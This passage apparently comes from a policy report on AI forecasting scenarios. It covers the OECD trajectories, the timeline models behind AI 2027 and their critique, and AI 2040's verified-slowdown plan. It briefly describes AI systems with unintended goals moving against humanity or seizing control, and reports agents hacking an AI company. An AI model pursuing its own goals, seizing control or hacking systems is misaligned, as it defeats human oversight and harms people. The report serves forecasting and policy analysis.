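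None of this shows that progress will accelerate in the OECD's sense. Bengio and colleagues note that METR's tasks are tidier than real software work, with little missing information and no need to coordinate with others. Progress Accelerates also requires AI that learns continually on the job and robots that can handle complex tasks in changing surroundings. Both Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates remain possible, and they will be hard to distinguish by task horizon unless someone builds reliable tests with tasks longer than 16 hours.

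### Policies for such a wide range

The OECD team advises policymakers to consider the full range of scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that surpasses people. It recommends no particular policy. Doing so would be difficult at the scale of these scenarios, which describe the best AI in the world and do not focus on any country, industry or public service.

An official would first have to allow for the time organisations take to adopt AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AI which matches doctors' diagnoses in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. If so, many hospitals in 2030 will be using AI of roughly 2026 standard, which a health ministry can already see. The OECD's range matters much sooner for software companies, where coding assistants spread within one to four years of release.

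The official would also need to know why AI had followed a given trajectory. Hobbs and colleagues allow for progress to stall because of technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy, and their scores are the same whatever the cause. But a collapse in investment could be a serious problem for a finance ministry, while a technical limit might hardly affect it. A government could also cause a stall by restricting AI development, much as climate policy can make a high-emissions pathway unlikely.

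The range of trajectories gives the most support to policies that are useful with the AI that already exists. For example, rules on who is liable when AI makes a costly mistake would be useful even if progress stalls, because people would go on adopting today's systems. The range gives very little support to large commitments that are hard to reverse. A power station built for data centres might be essential if progress continues and a waste of money if it stops.

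A government could also make a policy depend on measured progress. Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring concrete indicators, such as how AI performs on real-world tasks. A law might require extra safety checks once AI can complete tasks of a certain length, and it would do little harm if AI never got that far. But the government would have to pass it early. The length of task AI can complete would grow from 16 hours to 160 hours in about 23 months if it doubled every seven months, and in about 13 months if it doubled every four. A legislature that started on a two-year bill when AI reached 16 hours would finish after AI had passed 160.

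## AI 2027: a dated story with a probability model behind it

*AI 2027* tells a single story month by month, whereas the OECD's trajectories contain almost no dated events. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It came with separate forecasts, including ones for computing power, "timelines" (when key AI systems will arrive) and "takeoff" (how fast AI improves after that). Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

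### The story

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field by three to nine months. In mid-2025 AI agents are clumsy assistants. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AI has raised the company's "progress multiplier" to 1.5, meaning that a week of research on algorithms achieves as much as a week and a half without AI. China's government starts to merge its companies' AI research in mid-2026, and by the end of the year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. In January 2027 a new system, Agent-2, triples the pace of research. OpenBrain decides not to release it, but Chinese spies steal it in February.

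In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", and AI increasingly takes over its own development. Scott Alexander, another co-author, summarises the rest in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, while the United States and China both cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The story has two endings. In one, the AI has goals that nobody intended and may move against humanity as early as 2030, once it can run the economy without people. In the other, its developers give it the goals they want, and a small group of technology executives and American officials ends up with most of the power.

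AI 2027 describes worldwide effects, but one company and two governments make nearly all the decisions. An official in Britain or Brazil would have to work out separately what their own country could do.

### Two models of when a superhuman coder arrives

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. To qualify, a system must handle any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In addition, 5% of the company's computing power must be enough to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer.

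The forecasters' simpler model, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurement of the best public AI in March 2025, which had an 80% task horizon of 15 minutes. They then guess how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder. Lifland's middle estimate was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and Jurkovic's was six weeks, or about 250 hours. Both started with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

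With t in months from March 2025, the two main cases are:

Steady: H(t) = 15 minutes × 2^(t/4.5)

Accelerating: H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

As in the OECD's accelerating case, the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. Here the total is 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

| Date | 80% task horizon, steady | 80% task horizon, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
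| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| December 2028 | 256 hours | infinite |

The horizon reaches Lifland's 20,000 hours in spring 2031 on the steady curve and in spring 2028 on the accelerating one. It reaches Jurkovic's 250 hours in December 2028 and August 2027, respectively. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they release.

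The model also assumes that AI speeds up its own development. With every input at Lifland's middle value, the full model gives September 2028 for steady growth and January 2027 for accelerating growth. The speed-up brings these dates forward by nearly three years and about a year and a half, respectively.

The forecasters get probabilities by running the model thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a random value for every uncertain input from a range the forecaster has chosen. One run might draw a doubling time of three months, a required horizon of two working years and steady growth, and would then reach the required horizon in September 2028, before the other adjustments are applied. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is the share of runs that produce one by then.

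Most of the ranges are lognormal distributions, which exclude negative values and have a long upper tail. Their median is the geometric mean of the two ends. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, so its median was ten years (the square root of 1/12 × 1,200). A range that wide honestly reflects how uncertain he was, but the simulation only carries forward the uncertainty that the forecasters put into it. Its results don't show whether the formulas themselves are wrong.

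Lifland put more trust in a second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built, and then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work at an AI company. The middle estimates, in months of progress at 2024's pace, were:

| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
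| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The team asked FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, for a separate opinion. Its total is more than double Jurkovic's. The two estimates differ most, by about 15 months, on how long AI needs to learn to work without automatic feedback.

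The gaps model gave a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then adjusted for what the model left out and arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains FutureSearch's extra year mainly by the chance that governments intervene, or that the leading companies suffer setbacks or prioritize other products. Lifland's adjusted 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

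The takeoff forecast starts with the arrival of the superhuman coder. For each later milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it unaided, then divided by a progress multiplier that rises over time. If humans needed ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast throughout, the step would take six months. The multiplier is how the story fits many years of research into 2027.

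### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting and 2028 at publication, when Lifland's was 2031. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter test than most. Alexander said they kept 2027 as the story's date because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single most likely) year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

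A careful reader could have found this out, though the wording did not make it easy. A footnote on the front page, which *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes, describes the story as "something like our mode" and says the authors' medians are somewhat later. The introduction calls the story their "best guess". A box partway through calls the progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess". That phrase refers to how fast AI improves once the process has started, not to when it starts.

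Setting the story in the most likely year also meant that the date in the title could stay the same while the probability of that date fell considerably. When Lifland revised both models in May 2025, the gaps model's median for a superhuman coder moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Its most likely year had been 2027, and after the revision 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely.

### titotal's critique

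In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the timeline models, after reading both the code and the write-up. Its strongest objection was to the accelerating curve, which becomes infinite 45 months after the start whatever the starting horizon. AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day as AI that could manage 15 minutes. When another reader ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The original model also used a single value for the acceleration, 10%, although the result depends heavily on it.

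The past data could not justify the curve either. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, they fitted about equally well. But one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Six curves that all arguably fitted the data gave arrival times for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

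A separate objection concerned how much AI speeds up research. The model set the current progress multiplier at about 1.1, but when titotal ran it backwards, the multiplier for 2022 came out at about 0.6. That would mean AI tools slowed research down in 2022, before most researchers used them.

The write-up of the gaps model described fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores to find when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, it was well below the best humans' level, and AI had nearly reached it. Lifland replied that people had already scored above this fitted maximum, so it was plainly wrong. titotal also found that a graph the team had shared online as its prediction did not come from the model, and the team agreed.

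### The reply

The authors answered at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The strange multiplier for 2022 came from a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway from 1.1 to the 8.5 that he expected of a superhuman coder, the two methods give:

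Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

In the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

In the model, about half of AI progress came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. At the halfway point, overall progress was therefore about twice as fast as normal, when it should have been about 1.4 times as fast.

Fixing the bug made the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had largely inspired an earlier set of changes in May 2025. Together, the fix and those changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

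The authors defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than a 45% chance. Their main argument is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite task horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. A horizon that goes from 15 minutes to infinity in a finite time must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that very long tasks mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over between tasks more readily than specialist knowledge does.

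They also rejected the test with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

The argument from infinity is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, then checked his estimates against the formula and found it too aggressive at short horizons. That supports titotal's complaint about this particular curve, even if some acceleration comes eventually.

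The data so far can't show which curve is right. METR's best result in the spring of 2026, adjusted for its change of tests, was an 80% task horizon of about two hours, which is close to both curves. The curves separate clearly in 2027, but by then the accelerating one is above 16 hours, where METR considers its current measurements unreliable.

The larger disagreement is about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal would not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors agree with that recommendation, but reply that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". Someone deciding whether to start law school, for instance, has to assume something about whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off.

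The authors are right that refusing to give a number does not avoid the decision. But two outside readers and a few months of corrections nearly halved the model's most important probability, and nobody knows what a third reader would have found. The revised 30% is better treated as a rough range, perhaps 10% to 50%, than as a measurement. A reader who ruled out the accelerating curve but accepted the authors' other assumptions would still have got more than 10% from the mid-2025 version.

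### The new model and the revised dates

The team replaced both timeline models and the takeoff model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. Its main early milestone is the "automated coder", which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

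With every input at Lifland's middle value, the superhuman coder's forecast arrival moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one, about five years later. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. That change included fixing the bug and allowing for ideas getting harder to find, which the original model had left out. Another year came from slower growth in computing power and staff, and another from recognising that research needs computing power for experiments as well as people to run them. The last year came from revised input estimates, including a task horizon that had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model and did not depend on what AI did during 2025.

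Takeoff also became less certain. In the old takeoff model's middle case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's middle case, when better choices of experiment are the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

The authors' forecasts changed less than the model's because they had never fully trusted the old model. The first four rows below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the last two from AI Productivity (2026).

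| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because the team adopted a newer version of METR's tests. The table shows a gap of two and a half years because it compares AGI with an automated coder, which he expects to come first.

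In August 2026 the team reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. Besides task horizons, it now uses AI companies' revenue and its preferred measure, coding "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. A simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

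The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, while Anthropic staff reported an average of about 4 in a survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, the lower figure delays the automated coder to spring 2030 and the higher one brings it forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and task horizons gave him similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but he chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind, and the team acknowledges that this may have biased the results without anyone noticing.

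Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

The update also made the forecasts explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The IPCC's SRES scenarios left out climate policy in the same way, and forecasts like these suit a government that is deciding whether to intervene. The team admits that it had not been clear about this condition before and that some members had been making different assumptions, which makes its forecasts harder to compare over time.

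### How newspapers read it

The new model of December 2025 led to news stories about doomsday being postponed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline.

In its January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project identified three errors in articles about its work. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027. Several compared the old modal year with the date the new model gives when every input is at its median, which is a different statistic. Several also credited Kokotajlo with dates that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs.

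The statistics can differ a lot. In the old time-horizon model, the median date across all the simulations was August 2027, but a single run with Lifland's median inputs gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the type of growth. Kokotajlo's median for AGI later moved by about two and a half years, to December 2030, but a newspaper that compared this new median with the story's 2027 would report a delay of more than three years.

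The authors are partly to blame, and they partly accept this. They admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They have since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, though fewer people will read the foreword than see the year in the title.

Climate scientists had a similar problem when people began to treat RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although nobody had given that pathway a probability. *AI 2027* came with probabilities and people misread it anyway, so publishing them does not reliably prevent misreading. But because they were published, the authors could show exactly what they had believed in April 2025, which the designers of RCP8.5 could not do.

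### Grading the story

The team has also checked the scenario against events. For each measurable quantity, it compares the actual change with the change in the scenario over the same period. If a company's computing power triples in 12 months in the scenario but takes 16 months to triple in reality, the actual pace is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%, of the scenario's. The team then combines the results across quantities.

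Over 2025 as a whole, actual progress ran at about 65% of the story's pace. In August 2026 the team estimated the figure at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which quantities it counted and how it combined them. At 75%, the 27 months from April 2025 to mid-2027 would cover about 20 months of the story, and the team calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

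AI may not have sped up relative to the story, because the two figures do not measure quite the same things. The August grading dropped several older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The authors also grade their own predictions. They have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the story began, which makes progress on that measure look especially slow.

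The pace figure doesn't account for events that never happen. The team considered the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", fairly accurate. It considered the next one, "China Wakes Up", mostly inaccurate, since it saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies' research. That chapter's prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind was closer, as the gap was about four months by one index. The team's largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get, although it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

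Still, few scenario exercises could be graded this way. GO-Science, for example, moved its market crash from 2025 to 2028 without having to explain why. Readers can see what *AI 2027* gets wrong and roughly by how much, and its authors can adjust their later dates.

The most important part of the story can't be graded yet. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because it could extend existing trends until then. After that, the forecast depends on AI accelerating its own development. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace over the early chapters is therefore weak evidence about the later ones, in which the story speeds up.

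### Which conclusions survive a delay

The AI Futures Project left its main recommendations to a later scenario, *AI 2040*, so readers of *AI 2027* have to draw their own.

Plans that must be finished by a certain date are the most affected by differences between timeline forecasts. Suppose a government starts a five-year programme at the beginning of 2026 to learn how to check whether advanced AI has the goals its developers intended. Kokotajlo's median forecast, as of January 2026, implies about an even chance that AGI arrives before the programme ends. Lifland's implies that the researchers would probably have another four years to use what they learned. In April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028, the government would have had more reason to prefer quick, cruder measures than it does now.

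The case for protecting AI systems from theft hardly depends on the year. In the story, OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs but not a foreign intelligence service, and China steals Agent-2 as a result. In August 2026 the team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached even OpenBrain's level of security, though it thought their protection against theft of the models alone might be better. Defences against a foreign state take years to build, so a later timeline mainly improves the chance of having them ready. The case for requiring companies to tell the government about powerful unreleased systems is similar, because OpenBrain keeps its best system in-house and that would be the same problem in 2034.

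For some laws, the time between milestones matters more than their dates. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. If a legislature waited for the automated coder before starting on a bill that takes two years to pass, the chance that superintelligence would arrive first would be between 30% and 60%, whether the coder arrived in 2028 or 2038. These figures are one forecaster's judgement about a process nobody has observed, but they add to the case for passing such laws early, to take effect when a measured trigger is met.

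A delay can also change which companies are in the race. Kokotajlo still expects roughly the story's sequence of events, but he no longer expects any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's. If he is right, a policy built around supervising one dominant company would suit the situation poorly, even if every date in the story were right.

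## AI 2040: a dated recommendation

On 9 July 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a sequel about what governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but one "plausible enough to aim for". *AI 2040* is a normative scenario, like London's routes to a carbon-neutral city, but it runs year by year, and the group has said how likely it thinks the scenario is.

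### The agreement and its dates

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plot, called Plan A. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries stop training new AI while inspectors locate the world's AI chips. Research restarts in 2030 at a controlled pace, and companies must publish almost everything about how they train their systems. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level while researchers learn how to make it trustworthy. In 2040 the governments hand much of their control to AI and allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

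Neither government trusts the other, so the deal depends on counting chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports the team's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, doubts the deal would last fifty years. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan therefore has to achieve its aims within a decade or two.

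The story's 2030 date is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, for when AI would be doing all AI research, while 2040 comes from the plot. Alexander says that the story moves on to superintelligence soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI they trust by then advises it.

### Which percentage means what

Several percentages are associated with *AI 2040*, and readers easily confuse them. One is the chance that governments adopt the plan. The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July, gives the authors' range as 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Hamamoto, a business consultant who read the project's comparison of plans, reports 3 to 15%.

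Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

The authors also compared Plan A with the alternatives. The table below follows Hamamoto's account. Its first column of figures gives the range across five authors, and the other two give Eli Lifland's estimates of what would follow if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. "Takeover" means that AI with goals nobody intended seizes control.

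| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

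A further option, Plan S, would shut down frontier development indefinitely. The authors gave it no separate odds.

The first version of Hamamoto's article presented the 42% as the team's estimated chance of success, and he later corrected it. The figure applies only if the United States attempts Plan A. Someone who accepts Lifland's 42% and gives the plan a 15% chance of adoption should put the chance that it is adopted and succeeds at about 6%. If the chance of adoption is 3%, the combined chance is just over 1%.

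Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His co-authors agree on that ranking but not on the size of the gap. All of them put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A between 70% and 81%. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts it at 10% and Ryan Greenblatt at 55%, so Plan A would improve the chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Both recommend Plan A, but Greenblatt has less reason to accept large sacrifices for it.

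The estimates are also unstable. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under an earlier Plan A, which also involved about ten years of international caution, while the 2026 range implies 19 to 30%. Kokotajlo's 15% covers all catastrophes but is still lower than the 2026 range for takeover alone, so he may have had a better-run version of the plan in mind.

### Forecasting one's own advice

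AI 2040 recommends that governments adopt Plan A and predicts what would follow. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as the authors would expect, including by trying to cheat. Most of the plot after 2029 is therefore a conditional forecast. Kokotajlo's 15% and Lifland's 72% are also conditional, so nobody will be able to score them if no government tries the plan.

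The chance of adoption is harder to interpret, because AI 2040 was published to raise it. People may also react to the number itself. Suppose officials would ignore the plan if they read "5%", leaving its chance at 5%, but would open talks if they read "40%", raising its chance to 40%. Either forecast would then be correct once published. The EDHEC team had a similar problem with its climate probabilities, which it hoped governments would prove wrong.

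The 5 to 20% range is of little use to an American president because it includes a guess about what the president will do. The president needs to know how likely China would be to accept a deal and keep to it if the United States proposed one. AI 2040 simply has China accept, although much work went into making that believable.

For anyone deciding whether to promote Plan A, the useful number is how much their efforts would change its chances. If Plan A would otherwise lose to Plan D, Lifland's estimates give:

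Gain in the chance of avoiding takeover = (p₁ − p₀) × (72% − 25%)

Here p₁ is the chance of Plan A with the campaign and p₀ is the chance without it. A campaign that raised the chance of Plan A from 9% to 10% would add about half a percentage point to the chance of avoiding takeover, exactly as much as one that raised it from 59% to 60%. A low starting probability is therefore a reason to abandon the campaign only if it means the probability is hard to raise.

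### Hopes and expectations in one story

Richard Ngo, a paid part-time consultant on the project, published his remaining criticisms at the authors' request to accompany the launch. In *Selective optimism*, he describes *AI 2040* as an optimistic forecast, which leaves out both implausible futures and undesirable ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether the authors included an event because they want it or because they think nothing better is realistic.

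Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AI in 2040. It might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to win support for. Ngo would want a far slower handover. In the story, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and give it control a year later, which he thinks is too fast for most of them to understand and consent to. The authors may agree with him and believe that nothing slower is politically feasible, but readers could not tell that from the story.

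Ngo makes the same complaint about the pace of progress during the slowdown, which AI 2040 advertises as "five centuries in five years". He doubts that anyone wants that much change so quickly. He worries that when safety advocates present this pace as the cautious option, anything slower will look unrealistic.

Ngo advised removing every date after the agreement, because the pace from then on would depend on how alignment research went and what citizens voted for. AI 2040 kept those dates and has one in its title. Ngo fears many people will hear only that its authors want to hand power to AI by 2040.

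He is right about the later dates, and Alexander's remark about narrative flow supports him. AI 2040 needs a time limit because it predicts that the deal will eventually break down. But it could have recommended finishing the work within about fifteen years of the agreement, without assigning a year to each step.

The dates before the agreement matter more for policy. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, while the deal in the story begins in 2029. By his forecast, the deal has an even chance of coming too late to prevent the automation it is meant to control. He told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the story had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. Regulating first would bring some benefits even if the talks took too long, and he thinks it would make the American offer more credible.

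Ngo also objected that AI 2040 treats a race between the United States and China as inevitable, which could help bring one about. He expects both governments to become cautious because of AI's effects on their domestic politics. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, and that AI 2040 used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way. He was much less sympathetic to Ngo's claim that it accepted the idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities too uncritically, and pointed to his own long record of published predictions.

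None of this fully answers the complaint about mixing hopes with expectations. Kokotajlo came closer when 80,000 Hours asked him about specific parts of the plot. He said AI would probably advance a bit faster in 2027 and 2028 than the story shows. He also thought a major deal with China, a significant slowdown by the companies and total research transparency all seemed unlikely, with transparency probably the least likely. A note like that beside each chapter would have made it much easier for readers to tell the hopes from the expectations.

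### Is the plan too unlikely to bother with?

One online commenter argued that an honest estimate of the whole scenario's probability would be too low to make it worth thinking about. The commenter suggested persuading the most powerful companies and governments one at a time and passing more modest rules that encourage spending on safety. Another reader, commenting on the launch announcement, doubted that politicians would connect AI with China by 2028 and thought a frightened government might simply take over the AI companies.

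The odds in AI 2040 look rather high beside Kokotajlo's list of unlikely parts. For three steps to have a combined chance of 5 to 20%, they must average about 37 to 58% each, given that the earlier ones have happened. That is possible if a government willing to make the deal would probably accept the rest as well. The odds also cover anything similar to Plan A, so the chance that events closely follow the published story, with its particular elections and treaties, must be far smaller.

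Kokotajlo replied in Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen. Alexander gives a better defence, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman. He argues that major political change happens in crises, so it helps to have a plan ready when one comes.

Events later that month give this some support. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to Lawfare. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI research. But Plan A gained only 3 percentage points, so most of the 10 points Kokotajlo took from Plan D went to other outcomes.

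The modest alternative may also be a better use of effort. On Lifland's figures, replacing Plan D with domestic regulation (Plan C+) would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 20 percentage points, compared with 47 for Plan A. To reduce the risk of takeover by the same amount, a campaign for domestic regulation would have to raise the chance of its plan being adopted by a bit more than twice as much as a campaign for Plan A would. That may well be achievable, since domestic regulation needs no agreement with China. If Kokotajlo is right that domestic rules are the best way to start, both campaigns would begin by pushing for them.

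### What data-centre declaration needs from the story

Some proposals in *AI 2040* depend much less on the plot than others. In 2029, companies have to declare their chips if they have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million. Within a year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, worth roughly $18 million. Each side is then confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

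A government could require companies on its territory to make these declarations without a treaty, a pause in training or any view about 2040. The information would also be useful under other plans. Regulators would need it to enforce domestic limits under Plan C+. Under Plan B, the US government merges the main companies' computing power into one project, so it would have to know where that power is. A shutdown would require the information too. The lowest estimates for Plans A, B and C+ add up to 19%, so each of the five authors gives at least that chance to a future in which the US government would need it. Plan A alone may have as little as a 3% chance.

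Starting early would help whatever the timeline. In the story, inspectors at first can't trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because the chips are no longer in use. Each year of sales without declarations will probably leave more chips that nobody can find later.

The proposal relies on the assumption that dangerous AI will continue to need large data centres. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that Plan A does too little to stop them. Another thought that a small, slow regulator could control chips and factories much better than it could control new algorithms. A register would miss a dangerous system trained on a few hundred chips, even if every company obeyed the law.

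Other proposals would make little sense outside the story. To make the deal easier to reverse, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where their owners would destroy them if the agreement collapsed. No country would do this without an agreement. Total research transparency would also be much riskier for a country acting alone, because its rivals would learn its best methods and share none of their own. A dividend of $45,000 for every American adult in 2032 depends on the economy growing by about 50% in a year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, seriously doubts that such growth is realistic.

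The one-page summary of "AI 2040" for policymakers, published in September, recommends tracking computing power now, funding research on verification, and enforcing existing export controls better. An official could support all three while thinking that Plan A has almost no chance. But tracking computing power would not slow AI down by itself, and a later government would still have to decide what limits to set.

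## Role-playing games about advanced AI

A small team wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, so the plots depend on how that team expects presidents and company heads to behave. In a role-playing game, players play these leaders and make their decisions, while a facilitator works out what happens next. The record of the game is a scenario whose ending nobody chose in advance. The AI Futures Project drew on such games when it wrote *AI 2027*.

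Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to develop AI, in which the main rivals are the United States, China and their technology companies. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe its first two years, when they ran more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people. They think games suit this subject because the future of AI depends on how several powerful actors respond to one another, and one analyst can't easily work through all those responses.

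Avin and colleagues cite some evidence, from research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, that role-playing helps people predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the real decisions. This is a reason to trust a game somewhat more on how a negotiation might go, but not on how fast AI will improve, which the players' bargaining cannot reveal.

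### One turn of Intelligence Rising

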